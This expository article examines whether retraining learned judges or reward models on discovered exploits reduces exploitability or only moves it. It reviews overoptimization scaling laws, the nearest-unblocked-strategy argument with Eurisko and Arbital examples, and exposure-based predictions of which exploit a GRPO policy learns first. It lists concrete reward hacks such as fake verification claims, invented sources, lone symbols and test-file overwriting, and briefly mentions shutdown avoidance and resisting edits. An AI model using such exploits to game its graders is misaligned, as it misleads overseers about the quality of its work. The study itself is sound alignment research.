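# Whether retraining a learned judge on discovered exploits makes it less exploitable or moves the exploits elsewhere

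## Judges, exploits and what would count as fewer of them

A learned judge is a trained model whose score stands in for human approval or for correctness. Developers use one to train a language model on tasks that no program can mark, such as writing a short story or a counsellor's reply, when the training run produces far more answers than people could read. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions to score the answers. The judge may be a reward model, which outputs a number; a classifier, which sorts outputs into allowed and forbidden; a verifier, which accepts or rejects solutions; or a general language model with written instructions for grading. The model being trained to get high scores is called the policy.

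Training for high scores from a learned judge tends to produce outputs that benefit from the judge's mistakes. An exploit is an output that the judge scores highly but the gold standard, a better measure of quality, scores poorly. The usual fix is to label the discovered exploits as bad and retrain the judge on them. Researchers still disagree about whether the retrained judge has fewer exploits or just different ones, partly because "fewer" can mean several things.

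### Training against a judge

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, set out the basic arrangement: people give feedback, a reward model learns from it, and a second model trains on the reward model's scores. The feedback usually consists of comparisons. A person sees two answers to a prompt *x* and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores by assuming that the probability of preferring answer *y⁺* to answer *y⁻* depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

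$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))\big)}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts *r* to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

The policy then writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The training algorithm makes answers that score above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely. In the experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), each step used 32 prompts with 16 answers each, so a 200-step run produced about 100,000 scored answers.

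Most developers also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the resulting reward in the standard form, where π is the current policy and π₀ the one from which training began:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized.

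### Why high scores and high quality come apart

An early demonstration, which Leike and colleagues reproduce, used Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's reward-model score rose while its actual game score collapsed.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Policies then optimized against the small models while the large one kept the true score. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small judge's score went on rising. This is reward overoptimization. With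 *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the weight on the distance penalty above). The left-hand curve is for best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. It peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at *d* = α/β. The right-hand curve is for reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

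Noise in the judge accounts for part of the gap. If a score is quality plus random error, selecting high-scoring outputs also selects for errors that raised their scores. If quality and error vary equally, half of the apparent gain is error. This simple kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks, but it cannot make quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to outputs unlike anything in the judge's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data. The judge would learn to favour length, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers after length stopped helping.

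The KL penalty does little about either problem. It limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change the judge. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

More labels improve the judge, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL budget. The tests used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Taken at face value, the law implies that doubling 30,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by about 3 per cent. However, the theory assumes that labellers choose pairs without regard to quality.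 Someone repairing a judge aims the new labels at known failures, so the law can serve as a baseline for that effort but does not predict its results.

### The exploitable set and the patch

Write *J*(*x*, *y*) for the judge's score of output *y* to prompt *x*, and *G*(*x*, *y*) for the gold score. With a threshold *a* for "the judge likes it" and a threshold *b* for "it is actually poor", the exploitable set is

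$$E = \{(x,y) : J(x,y) > a \ \text{ and } \ G(x,y) < b\}$$

The set contains every exploit of the judge, including undiscovered ones. It changes when the judge changes, but not when the policy does. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same construction for judges that only accept or reject. The set of accepted wrong answers stays fixed throughout training, while training changes how often the policy samples from it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, only differences between scores are meaningful, so a retrained reward model may have a different zero. Anyone comparing the set before and after retraining must therefore first put the two judges on a common scale.

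Developers intend some judges to predict what people would approve of if they were better informed and had reflected on it, and no gold standard for that exists. Experiments therefore use stand-ins, such as a larger reward model, a rule-based checker or a panel of experts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up omits any gap between what labellers mark and what they actually want, and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Baldo and colleagues use MindEval, a benchmark of counselling conversations. A language model scores it, so they repeated the scoring with two other models.

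A patch is a change to the judge meant to stop known exploits. It can be a written rule or a penalty, but it is usually retraining, which is part of a four-step cycle.

1. *Find.* People or another model go through outputs that the judge scored highly and look for bad ones. The judge's own verdicts cannot do this job. Moya and colleagues prove that the full training record, gradients included, looks statistically the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so the finder needs information from outside.
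2. *Label.* The finder checks the suspects against the gold standard and records them as bad. For a Bradley-Terry judge this means pairing each exploit with a good answer to the same prompt.
3. *Retrain.* The developer adds the new examples to the old data and trains the judge again.
4. *Optimize again.* A policy trains against the new judge, and whatever exploits it turns up go back to the first step.

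Leike and colleagues recommended the middle part of this cycle in 2018 but warned that it might require an impractical amount of data. Practitioners call the whole cycle iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) when it is repeated with new comparisons each round.

Retraining a judge on discovered exploits could in principle lead to shrinkage, relocation or any mixture of the two. Shrinkage means that exploits become rarer, harder to find or less harmful, even for an attacker that trains against the retrained judge. Relocation means that optimization finds other exploits with similar effort and that these do similar harm.

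### Four measures that can disagree

Nobody can list the exploitable set, since the possible outputs are practically endless. Researchers measure its shadow in one of four ways.

The *ordinary error share* is the fraction of everyday outputs, sampled before any optimization against the judge, that are exploits. It is easy to estimate. *Attack cost* is the compute that a fresh attacker needs to find an exploit, or the working time if the attacker is a person. The *family count* is the number of distinct exploit families. A family is a group of exploits that work for the same reason, such as unsupported claims of correctness, so the count depends on how the counter groups them. *Gold loss* is the quality lost to optimization. It can be measured from the policy's own peak. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling run, for example, MindEval scores fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 while the judge's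 score climbed. It can also be measured against a control. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this by comparing policies trained on flawed checkers with one trained on an exact checker.

An example with invented numbers shows how these measures can give different results. A judge marks 10,000 outputs from an untrained policy and wrongly accepts 120. Of these, 108 claim a check that never took place ("I have verified this result") and 12 cite a source that does not exist. The developer labels the 108 false claims of a check and retrains the judge, and the new judge rejects all of them. The developer then trains one policy against each judge, from the same starting point. The policy trained against the old judge ends up claiming a check in nearly every answer, while the one trained against the new judge ends up inventing a source in nearly every answer, and its answers are just as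 bad.

| Measure | Original judge | Patched judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors in 10,000 outputs | 120 | 12 |
| Average number of samples to draw one exploit | 83 | 833 |
| Known families still open | 2 | 1 |
| Gold loss after optimization, in points | 20 | 20 |

Three rows improve and the last does not change. The tenfold rise in samples is also a smaller improvement than it looks, because best-of-*n* sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.4 at *n* = 83 and about 5.7 at *n* = 833, a modest extra distance for a policy in training. At 512 answers per step, such a policy would produce an invented source within its first two steps on average, and the judge's approval would then make invented sources more frequent.

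Experiments also show that some of a judge's errors do far more damage than others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty verifiers, describes arithmetic tasks in which the judge wrongly accepted answers that contained a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. With the opener "Certainly", it levelled off at 64.3 per cent, and a trigger that worked only half the time caused no comparable harm. The damage varied with how much reward the trigger earned and how often the policy produced it at the start.

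The measures can also disagree in the other direction, when a judge becomes harder to exploit but its ordinary error rate stays the same. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt, and then retrained it on passages that had fooled it. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages in ordinary test data both before and after retraining. But the time paid attackers needed to find a new exploit rose from 13 minutes to 26 with a word-substitution tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

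### Replayed exploits and fresh attackers

The easiest test of a patch is to replay the old exploits and see whether the judge now rejects them. In the invented example it rejects all 108, but it would do so whether the patch had reduced the number of exploits or moved them elsewhere. Even a judge that had memorized the list would pass. A replay confirms that the retraining took effect, but it doesn't test anything outside the list.

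A fresh attacker is a policy or adversary that trains against the patched judge. Given the same starting point and budget as the attacker that beat the old judge, it can find exploits the patch missed, and the gold standard then measures how much harm it did and how soon. If it needs far more compute or does far less damage, the exploitable set has shrunk meaningfully. If it finds a new exploit about as quickly as the old attacker did, the patch has moved the problem. Researchers made the same comparison when they repaired Go-playing programs and then trained new adversaries against them. A successful attack proves that exploits remain, but a failed one only shows that this attacker did not find them within its budget.

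### What people expect a patch to do

On the optimistic view, retraining a judge on some exploits also removes related ones. The judge learns from the labelled examples why they are bad, rejects similar exploits it has never seen, and eventually has no errors left to exploit. Leike and colleagues held that improving the reward model can solve such gaming in principle, but they called whether it can do so in practice one of the biggest open questions and possibly the approach's greatest weakness. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers some support for the optimistic view. A penalty for detected cheating on a number puzzle also reduced cheating on other programming tasks, from 0.38 to 0.15 on one test set and from 0.14 to 0.03 on another. However, these figures measure the policy's behaviour, and since no attacker was trained on those other tasks, they cannot show that fewer exploits were available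 there.

Others expect patches only to redirect the policy, because a few labels cannot cover endless possible outputs and optimization searches whatever they leave uncovered. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs built from discovered exploits to some 30,000 original ones and trained a new policy against the new judge. Benchmark quality again rose and then fell, and the exploits were mostly different from the earlier ones. The judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, so it did not reflect the decline or the new exploits. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), loopholes kept accumulating through 100 rounds of patching, and later outputs often kept the old mechanism while fitting the wording of the patch. Many of those patches addressed the visible form of an exploit rather than its cause, so the result counts against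 shallow patches more than against patching in general. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploitation of a flawed and static judge as inevitable and includes updating the judge along with the policy among its remedies.

A middle position is that patches make exploitation harder without ending it. Ziegler and colleagues' results fit this position best. Their attackers took twice as long but still succeeded, and the passages they found were less egregious, with injuries more often implied than stated. How much the extra time matters depends on the attacker. It may deter a person who works by the hour, but a policy in training can often make up for it with a somewhat longer run.

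## The argument that a blocked exploit is replaced by a similar one

The expectation that patches only redirect a policy rests largely on an argument called the nearest unblocked strategy. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the standard version. An AI system picks the action its goals rank highest, *X*, which turns out to be bad. The programmers add a penalty for *X*, and the system picks the highest-ranked action that remains. Similar actions probably share whatever made *X* rank highest, so the next choice may be an *X′* that differs from *X* just enough to escape the penalty.

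### The happiness example

Arbital illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for administering heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They extend the penalty to every prohibited drug, and it considers developing a new drug that isn't on the list. They penalize forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After the programmers add a penalty for persuasion, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. Later it becomes capable enough to resist further editing, and it discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

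Arbital writes *U*ᵢ for the system's goals in round *i* and *P*ᵢ for the penalty that the programmers add to them:

$$U_{i+1} = U_i + P_i$$

Right after the patch, the best available option under the new goals is harmless. The next harmful option appears only when the system can consider more options. For a policy trained against a judge, this happens when the developer lengthens the training run or starts from a stronger model, so a patch that works for one policy can fail for its successor.

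A heavier penalty would not have helped much in this story. Leike and colleagues point out that blocking an action can be more effective than penalizing it, because larger rewards later on can outweigh the penalty. But neither a penalty for heroin nor a ban on it would cover cocaine.

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes will fail and the problem will reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable. Arbital traces most alleged cases to one of two causes. Sometimes the bad behaviour is useful for almost any goal, as avoiding shutdown might be, so an AI has many reasons to find another way to do it. In other cases, the behaviour people want is too complicated for a simple rule to capture. Learned judges mainly face the second problem, since a policy can benefit from a judge's mistakes without making long-term plans.

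Arbital's preferred remedy is to list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden, so that the system can take only the kinds of action that people have actively approved. For a judge, this would mean giving a low score to any output that doesn't resemble the good answers in its training data. An undiscovered exploit would then fail unless it looked like an approved answer, but unfamiliar good answers would fail too. Leike and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, so a judge of this kind would have given it a low score, even though it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

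### What the argument assumes

Arbital lists three conditions under which it expects similar exploits to keep appearing.

- *A search for whatever meets a criterion.* If a search is blocked at *X*, it may come upon an *X′* that meets the same criterion.
- *A rich domain.* In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who forbids the centre square can check the whole board and confirm that no other square works the same way. Nobody can do this for all the ways to make a person feel happy.
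- *No exact test of value.* Good chess moves are hard to identify, but a chess program can tell exactly which final positions are wins, so nobody has to keep patching its idea of good play. A very early program might still have had the problem. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, a ban on that move might well have sent the queen to the left edge.

Reinforcement learning against a learned judge meets all three conditions. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and even if nearly all are nonsense, too many remain for anyone to check. Developers use a learned judge because they have no exact test.

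Arbital also gives the example of businesses that obey only the letter of the law. After a government bans a profitable practice, they often switch to one that barely complies. The article calls law-abiding humans a poor analogy for algorithms, so the example shows that the pattern occurs but is weak evidence of how often it occurs in machine learning.

The three conditions explain why another exploit is likely to turn up, but not how many rounds of patching are needed before no more appear. The stronger claim that patching is futile requires two more conditions. The judge must score many exploits above the best honest answer, meaning the best answer that is also good by the gold standard. Each patch must also cover particular instances of an exploit without removing the reason the judge overrated them.

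### Eurisko and the changing rules of a wargame

A case from the early 1980s shows what can happen when someone patches a scoring system and the same optimizer is run against it again. Eurisko was a program that discovered rules of thumb and used them to make further discoveries. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, who wrote it, entered it in a national tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller, in which players design fleets of ships under many constraints. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes fleets of up to 100 ships, with about 50 parameters per ship and around 10 values for each parameter. The rules stood in for realistic naval combat, much as a judge stands in for human approval.

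Most players in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Lenat won the tournament with Eurisko's fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship too agile for ordinary enemies to hit. If the battle went badly, Lenat could leave this ship at the front, withdraw and repair all the others, and effectively start again.

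Lenat said that Eurisko had found loopholes, not principles of naval design. Under the rule for crew losses, for example, a hit cut a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982. They prohibited repairs during battle, for example, which made the ship that nobody could hit almost useless. Many of Eurisko's best designs became illegal or ineffective, but it won again with a different fleet. Most of the new ships were very fast and had no armour, and a ship with almost no defences played a key part in the final.

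The Eurisko case is good evidence that blocking some exploits can leave others that work just as well. It is weaker evidence that the replacement will resemble the original, because slow ships with heavy armour gave way to fast ships with none. Eurisko searched for both fleets in the same way. In its first year it had learned that the best designs usually went almost to an extreme, and this rule still worked after that year's designs had stopped working.

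It also made the second attack quicker. Lenat told George Johnson that the organizers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*). In the first year, a week would not have been enough for the program to find a winning fleet. An attacker that remembers how it beat the old version may therefore need less effort than one that starts from nothing, so testing a patch only against fresh attackers could make it look stronger than it is.

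The case is a limited guide to learned judges. The organizers changed written rules rather than retraining a judge on examples. Lenat also went through Eurisko's results every morning, removing bad ideas and rewarding good ones, and he claimed 60 per cent of the credit. The details in both accounts come mostly from him. The case also doesn't show whether further patching would eventually have worked. The organizers planned more changes for 1983, including a ban on fuel tanks that ships could jettison. But according to Lenat, they also said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, and he withdrew.

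### When the cycle stops

The argument becomes easier to test once it includes a condition for stopping. Let *R* be the set of outputs that a policy can reach within its training budget. A policy that optimizes all the way settles on whichever output in *R* has the highest judge score. If that output is an exploit, the developer patches it and trains again, and the policy settles on the next highest. This goes on as long as some reachable exploit scores above every reachable honest answer. It stops when

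$$\max_{y \in R,\; G(x,y) < b} J(x,y) \;<\; \max_{y \in R,\; G(x,y) \ge b} J(x,y)$$

where *J* is the judge's score, *G* the gold score and *b* the threshold for a poor answer. The judge can still have exploits when this happens. They just have to score lower than an honest answer that the policy can also find.

Suppose the best honest answer scores 7.0 and there are four exploit families. False claims that a check was done score 9.0, invented sources 8.6, flattery 8.1 and padding 6.5. Each patch removes one whole family and changes nothing else.

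| Patches so far | Best remaining exploit | Best honest answer | Where the policy ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | False claims of a check |
| 1 | 8.6 | 7.0 | Invented sources |
| 2 | 8.1 | 7.0 | Flattery |
| 3 | 6.5 | 7.0 | Honest answers |

Three patches are enough, and padding never has to be patched. But if all the exploits are equally harmful, quality doesn't improve at all until the third patch, which brings the whole improvement. After two patches, a developer who looks only at quality can't tell whether one more is needed or a thousand. The scores are more informative. The best exploit's lead over the best honest answer falls from 2.0 to 1.6 to 1.1, which suggests that the patches are making progress. A lead that fell from 2.0 to 1.99 to 1.98 would suggest that each patch was removing one exploit and leaving others very similar to it.

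Patches can also lower the scores of honest answers. Some honest answers report checks that took place and cite sources that exist, and a crude patch against false claims will lower their scores too. If the three patches together bring the best honest answer down from 7.0 to 6.0, padding becomes the best strategy at 6.5, although its own score hasn't changed. A fourth patch might fix this, but if many other families of exploits score between 6 and 7, all of them now outscore the best honest answer.

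The number of patches needed also depends heavily on how much each one removes. Suppose a policy can reach a million poor answers, each of which deserves a score four points below the best honest answer, and the judge's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one point. About 32 of the poor answers will then score above the honest one. If each patch removes only one, the developer needs about 32 patches. If the poor answers deserve only three points less, the number is about 1,350. With a billion reachable poor answers, the two figures become roughly 32,000 and 1.35 million. Independent errors are the worst case, because a label on one exploit then carries no information about any other. If the errors share causes, one patch can remove thousands of exploits.

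A policy that pays a KL penalty doesn't settle on a single answer. The best it can do under the penalized reward is to give each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(J(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and β the weight on the penalty. At β = 0.5, a lead of two points makes an exploit about 55 times more likely relative to the honest answer than it was at the start. At β = 0.2 the factor is about 22,000. A high-scoring exploit can thus stay rare if the starting policy almost never produced it, and padding can still turn up occasionally after the cycle has officially stopped. The policy's initial habits therefore matter alongside the scores.

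### Three replies

In the comments on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that people are unlikely to build a system that maximizes something and rules out bad solutions with makeshift penalties, because such a design looks doomed. He took the argument as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who edited the article, answered that even systems built around human approval would probably end up maximizing something over a rich space of options. They disagreed about whether future systems would meet the condition of searching for whatever scores highest. For the training described here, the evidence favours Yudkowsky. A reward model isn't an explicitly defined goal, yet Gao and colleagues' policies still pushed its score up while quality fell. Christiano's reply would apply to a system that used human judgements without optimizing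 hard against a fixed model of them.

Another reply is that patches can cover more than the specific exploits labelled, because a judge can learn what different patches have in common. Suppose a developer labels as bad some answers that falsely claim to have checked something, invent sources or make up test results. A judge that generalizes well would learn that answers should not claim evidence that doesn't exist, and would reject a fabricated quotation even if none had been labelled.

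Arbital answers that the common feature may be simple only to a human. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated shape that a list of examples is unlikely to specify. The article makes the same point about labelled examples of bad behaviour, so the argument applies to retraining as well as to written penalties. But this shows only that the concept is hard to build from scratch. Leike and colleagues suggest that a system may already have learned high-level concepts close to what people intend, in which case far fewer labels might be enough to identify the right one. They add that systems that don't generalize as humans do may still go wrong in surprising ways.

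The judge may also learn the wrong common feature. Discovered exploits are all bad, but they were also all noticed by a reviewer. A judge trained on them may get better at rejecting conspicuous exploits but no better at rejecting subtle ones.

An experiment could test how far this reply holds for a given judge. The developer would retrain the judge on some labeled families of exploits, leaving out another family that also scores above honest answers. If the omitted family then scored below honest answers, and a policy trained against the new judge didn't return to it, the judge would have learned more than the labeled exploits. If the omitted family's scores didn't change, the judge would have learned only about the families it was trained on.

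Leike and colleagues propose looking for exploits before the policy finds them. They suggest training agents to discover weaknesses in the reward model, including the smallest change to an input that leads to an unacceptable outcome. People would then label the failures, as in any other repair. They compare these agents to red teams, groups that organizations use to attack their own defences. They also recommend updating the reward model while the policy trains, so that people can correct an exploit soon after it appears. Because feedback on what the policy has already done always comes late, they also want feedback on things it has never done, perhaps as general descriptions in ordinary language.

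Under this proposal, blocked exploits do have replacements, but few enough to find and label. Leike and colleagues give it some support in principle. They note that if acceptable behaviour is possible, some reward function rewards only acceptable behaviour, and that a sufficiently large model with unlimited data of the right kind could learn that function, if only by memorizing it as a table. But they warn that the method could work and still need more labels than developers can afford.

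A developer could check this by tracking, over several rounds of repair, how many new labels each round needs and how far the best exploit found by a policy trained against the latest judge scores above the best honest answer. If that gap shrinks steadily while the number of labels stays level or falls, patching is affordable and will probably end. If each round needs more labels than the last and the gap barely shrinks, the developer will run out of money before fixing all the exploits.

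## Which exploit a policy finds next

A policy learns only from the answers it writes during training, so the exploit it learns may not be the one the judge scores highest. A flaw in the judge does no harm if the policy never writes an answer that exploits it.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model that checked maths answers against a reference. The new verifier was more accurate on ordinary test answers. But after about 450 iterations of training against it, a policy began answering with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier marked correct. The same policy model never exploited the original verifier, although that verifier had accepted lone symbols in 24 per cent of direct tests. Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit this flaw.

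*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a more exact explanation. Training can reinforce an exploit only when the policy samples it and the judge accepts it, so reinforcement depends on how often both happen together.

### How GRPO reinforces an exploit

Both groups used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It follows the usual pattern of favouring answers that score above the average for their prompt, but it measures the difference in standard deviations. Within the group of answers to one prompt, an answer with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

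$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose the judge scores accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0. If it accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.47, and if it accepts six, each has an advantage of 0.54. An accepted exploit therefore has more than four times the advantage when every other answer fails than when five others are accepted. Most of the difference comes from subtracting the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation adds to it because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the deviation is small when nearly all the answers to a prompt fail or nearly all succeed.

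### Exposure and expected advantage

Lyu and colleagues combine two measurements that a developer can make before training. A family's propensity, *p*, is the share of the starting policy's answers that belong to it. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is how often the judge accepts those answers as correct. With *N* answers per training step,

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

This is the number of rewarded exploits from that family that the developer should expect in each step at the start of training.

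Exposure counts rewards but ignores how much each one is worth. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q*₀ of all the starting policy's answers. An accepted exploit then gains in proportion to 1 − *q*₀, and a rejected one loses in proportion to *q*₀. On average the family gains in proportion to FPR(1 − *q*₀) − (1 − FPR)*q*₀, which simplifies to FPR − *q*₀. Dividing by the standard deviation and multiplying by propensity gives the expected-advantage score:

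$$\frac{p\,(\text{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

An exploit should spread only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's typical answer. For example, on hard prompts, where the judge accepts 20 per cent of answers, a family of exploits with a 60 per cent false-positive rate has an expected advantage of 1.0 per sample. On easy prompts, where the judge accepts 64 per cent, its expected advantage is slightly below zero. The family would still be rewarded there, but less often than honest answers.

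### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths problems with integer answers. A judge supplied the only reward, and a rule-based checker hidden from the policy served as the gold standard. They looked for 14 exploit families, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues' tests. These included lone symbols, gibberish, fake system notices, claims of authority ("with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct") and empty openers such as "Thought process:".

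The policy almost never produced any of these on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers belonged to one of the families, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with exploits. Each family made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so an exploit that a judge readily accepted could be common in one version and rare in another.

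They measured each family's propensity by sampling the fine-tuned policies, and measured the false-positive rates by showing each of seven judges a fixed example from every family on 471 problems. After recording their predictions, they ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps, with 256 answers per step. Three of these runs were controls without planted exploits. They counted a family as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

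The policy exploited at least one family in 12 runs, and each time it started with the family that had the highest exposure. In 5 of those runs, that family had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. The table also gives the AUROC for the 24 runs with the four judges that Lyu and colleagues chose as their main test. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen exploited family above a randomly chosen unexploited one, and guessing would give 0.5.

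| Measure | First exploit predicted correctly, out of 12 runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank families | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure on AUROC, since no policy can gain from a family that the judge always rejects. It does much worse at predicting which family a policy will exploit first among those the judge often accepts. Ordinary accuracy does worse than chance, because the less accurate judges had less trouble with exploits more often than not.

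The results also help explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Their fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 per cent, compared with 13 and 37 per cent for the original. When trained on hard prompts, all three starting policies learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, but only one of the same three learned to exploit the original. In the main runs, the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred was 1.92. Of the three runs against the original verifier, only the one that led to exploitation had any family with an exposure above that level.

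Exposure also predicted the timing. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two families, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. In two of them, the policy exploited claims of authority before empty claims of proof, although the judge accepted 61 per cent of the claims of authority and 90 per cent of the empty claims of proof. The policy had produced claims of authority about four to five and a half times as often.

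All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy prompts, even families with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. The judges accepted exploits equally often on both sets, but each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on the hard set. The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. *Checking the Checkers* describes a similar pattern in policies that can modify their own verifier. Their first attempts may fail and die out, and later attempts succeed most readily when honest rewards are scarce. A developer who tests a patched judge only on problems the policy can already solve could easily miss an exploit that would spread on harder ones.

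### Where propensity comes from

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the judge's mistake the same size and varied what the policy had to do to benefit from it. Their judge added a fixed bonus to any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. In six of the eight settings, a 4-billion-parameter policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, perhaps because it hardly ever produced the feature.

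Exploitation came sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. Rewarding those answers may also have made the feature more common. Exposure leaves out this effect. The effect matters little for Lyu and colleagues' families because they contain no real mathematical work, but it could matter a great deal for exploits such as flattery or padding, which can accompany a good answer.

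Some exploits are also hard to produce reliably. When Wang and colleagues asked the policy for each feature, it produced a required format in only 66 per cent of attempts and the other features in at least 95 per cent. The format exploit also spread unusually slowly after the policy found it.

Fine-tuning data can influence which exploit appears and how soon. In *Countdown-Code*, about 1.2 per cent of the examples used to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model showed cheating. After reinforcement learning, the model cheated almost entirely by overwriting the file that tested its answers. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without those examples changed the target number in the problem instead. The models also differed in size, so the examples may not fully explain the difference. In tests on three small models with equal amounts of fine-tuning data, cheating began later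 when 5 per cent of the examples showed it than when 10 or 20 per cent did.

Lyu and colleagues' evidence is narrower than its near-perfect score suggests. It comes from one small policy, and in the main runs they had replaced about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples with exploits. The policy might also find exploits with lower exposures in runs longer than 300 steps. More importantly for repairs, the method can only predict which known exploit comes next, because nobody can calculate the exposure of an exploit family that nobody has thought of. A larger policy may find an exploit from such a family.

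### Blocking one exploit by rule

Lyu and colleagues also simulated the simplest possible patch, a rule that rejects every answer from one family and leaves the judge's other verdicts alone. They recorded their predictions in advance, then repeated four runs with this rule, using the same starting policy, judge and random seed as before. The policy found something to exploit in all four.

In two runs, the rule blocked the exploit family with the highest false-positive rate. The policy's first exploit did not change, because the policy had already been using a different family. A developer who tested only the judge and fixed its most frequent mistake would have left that exploit open.

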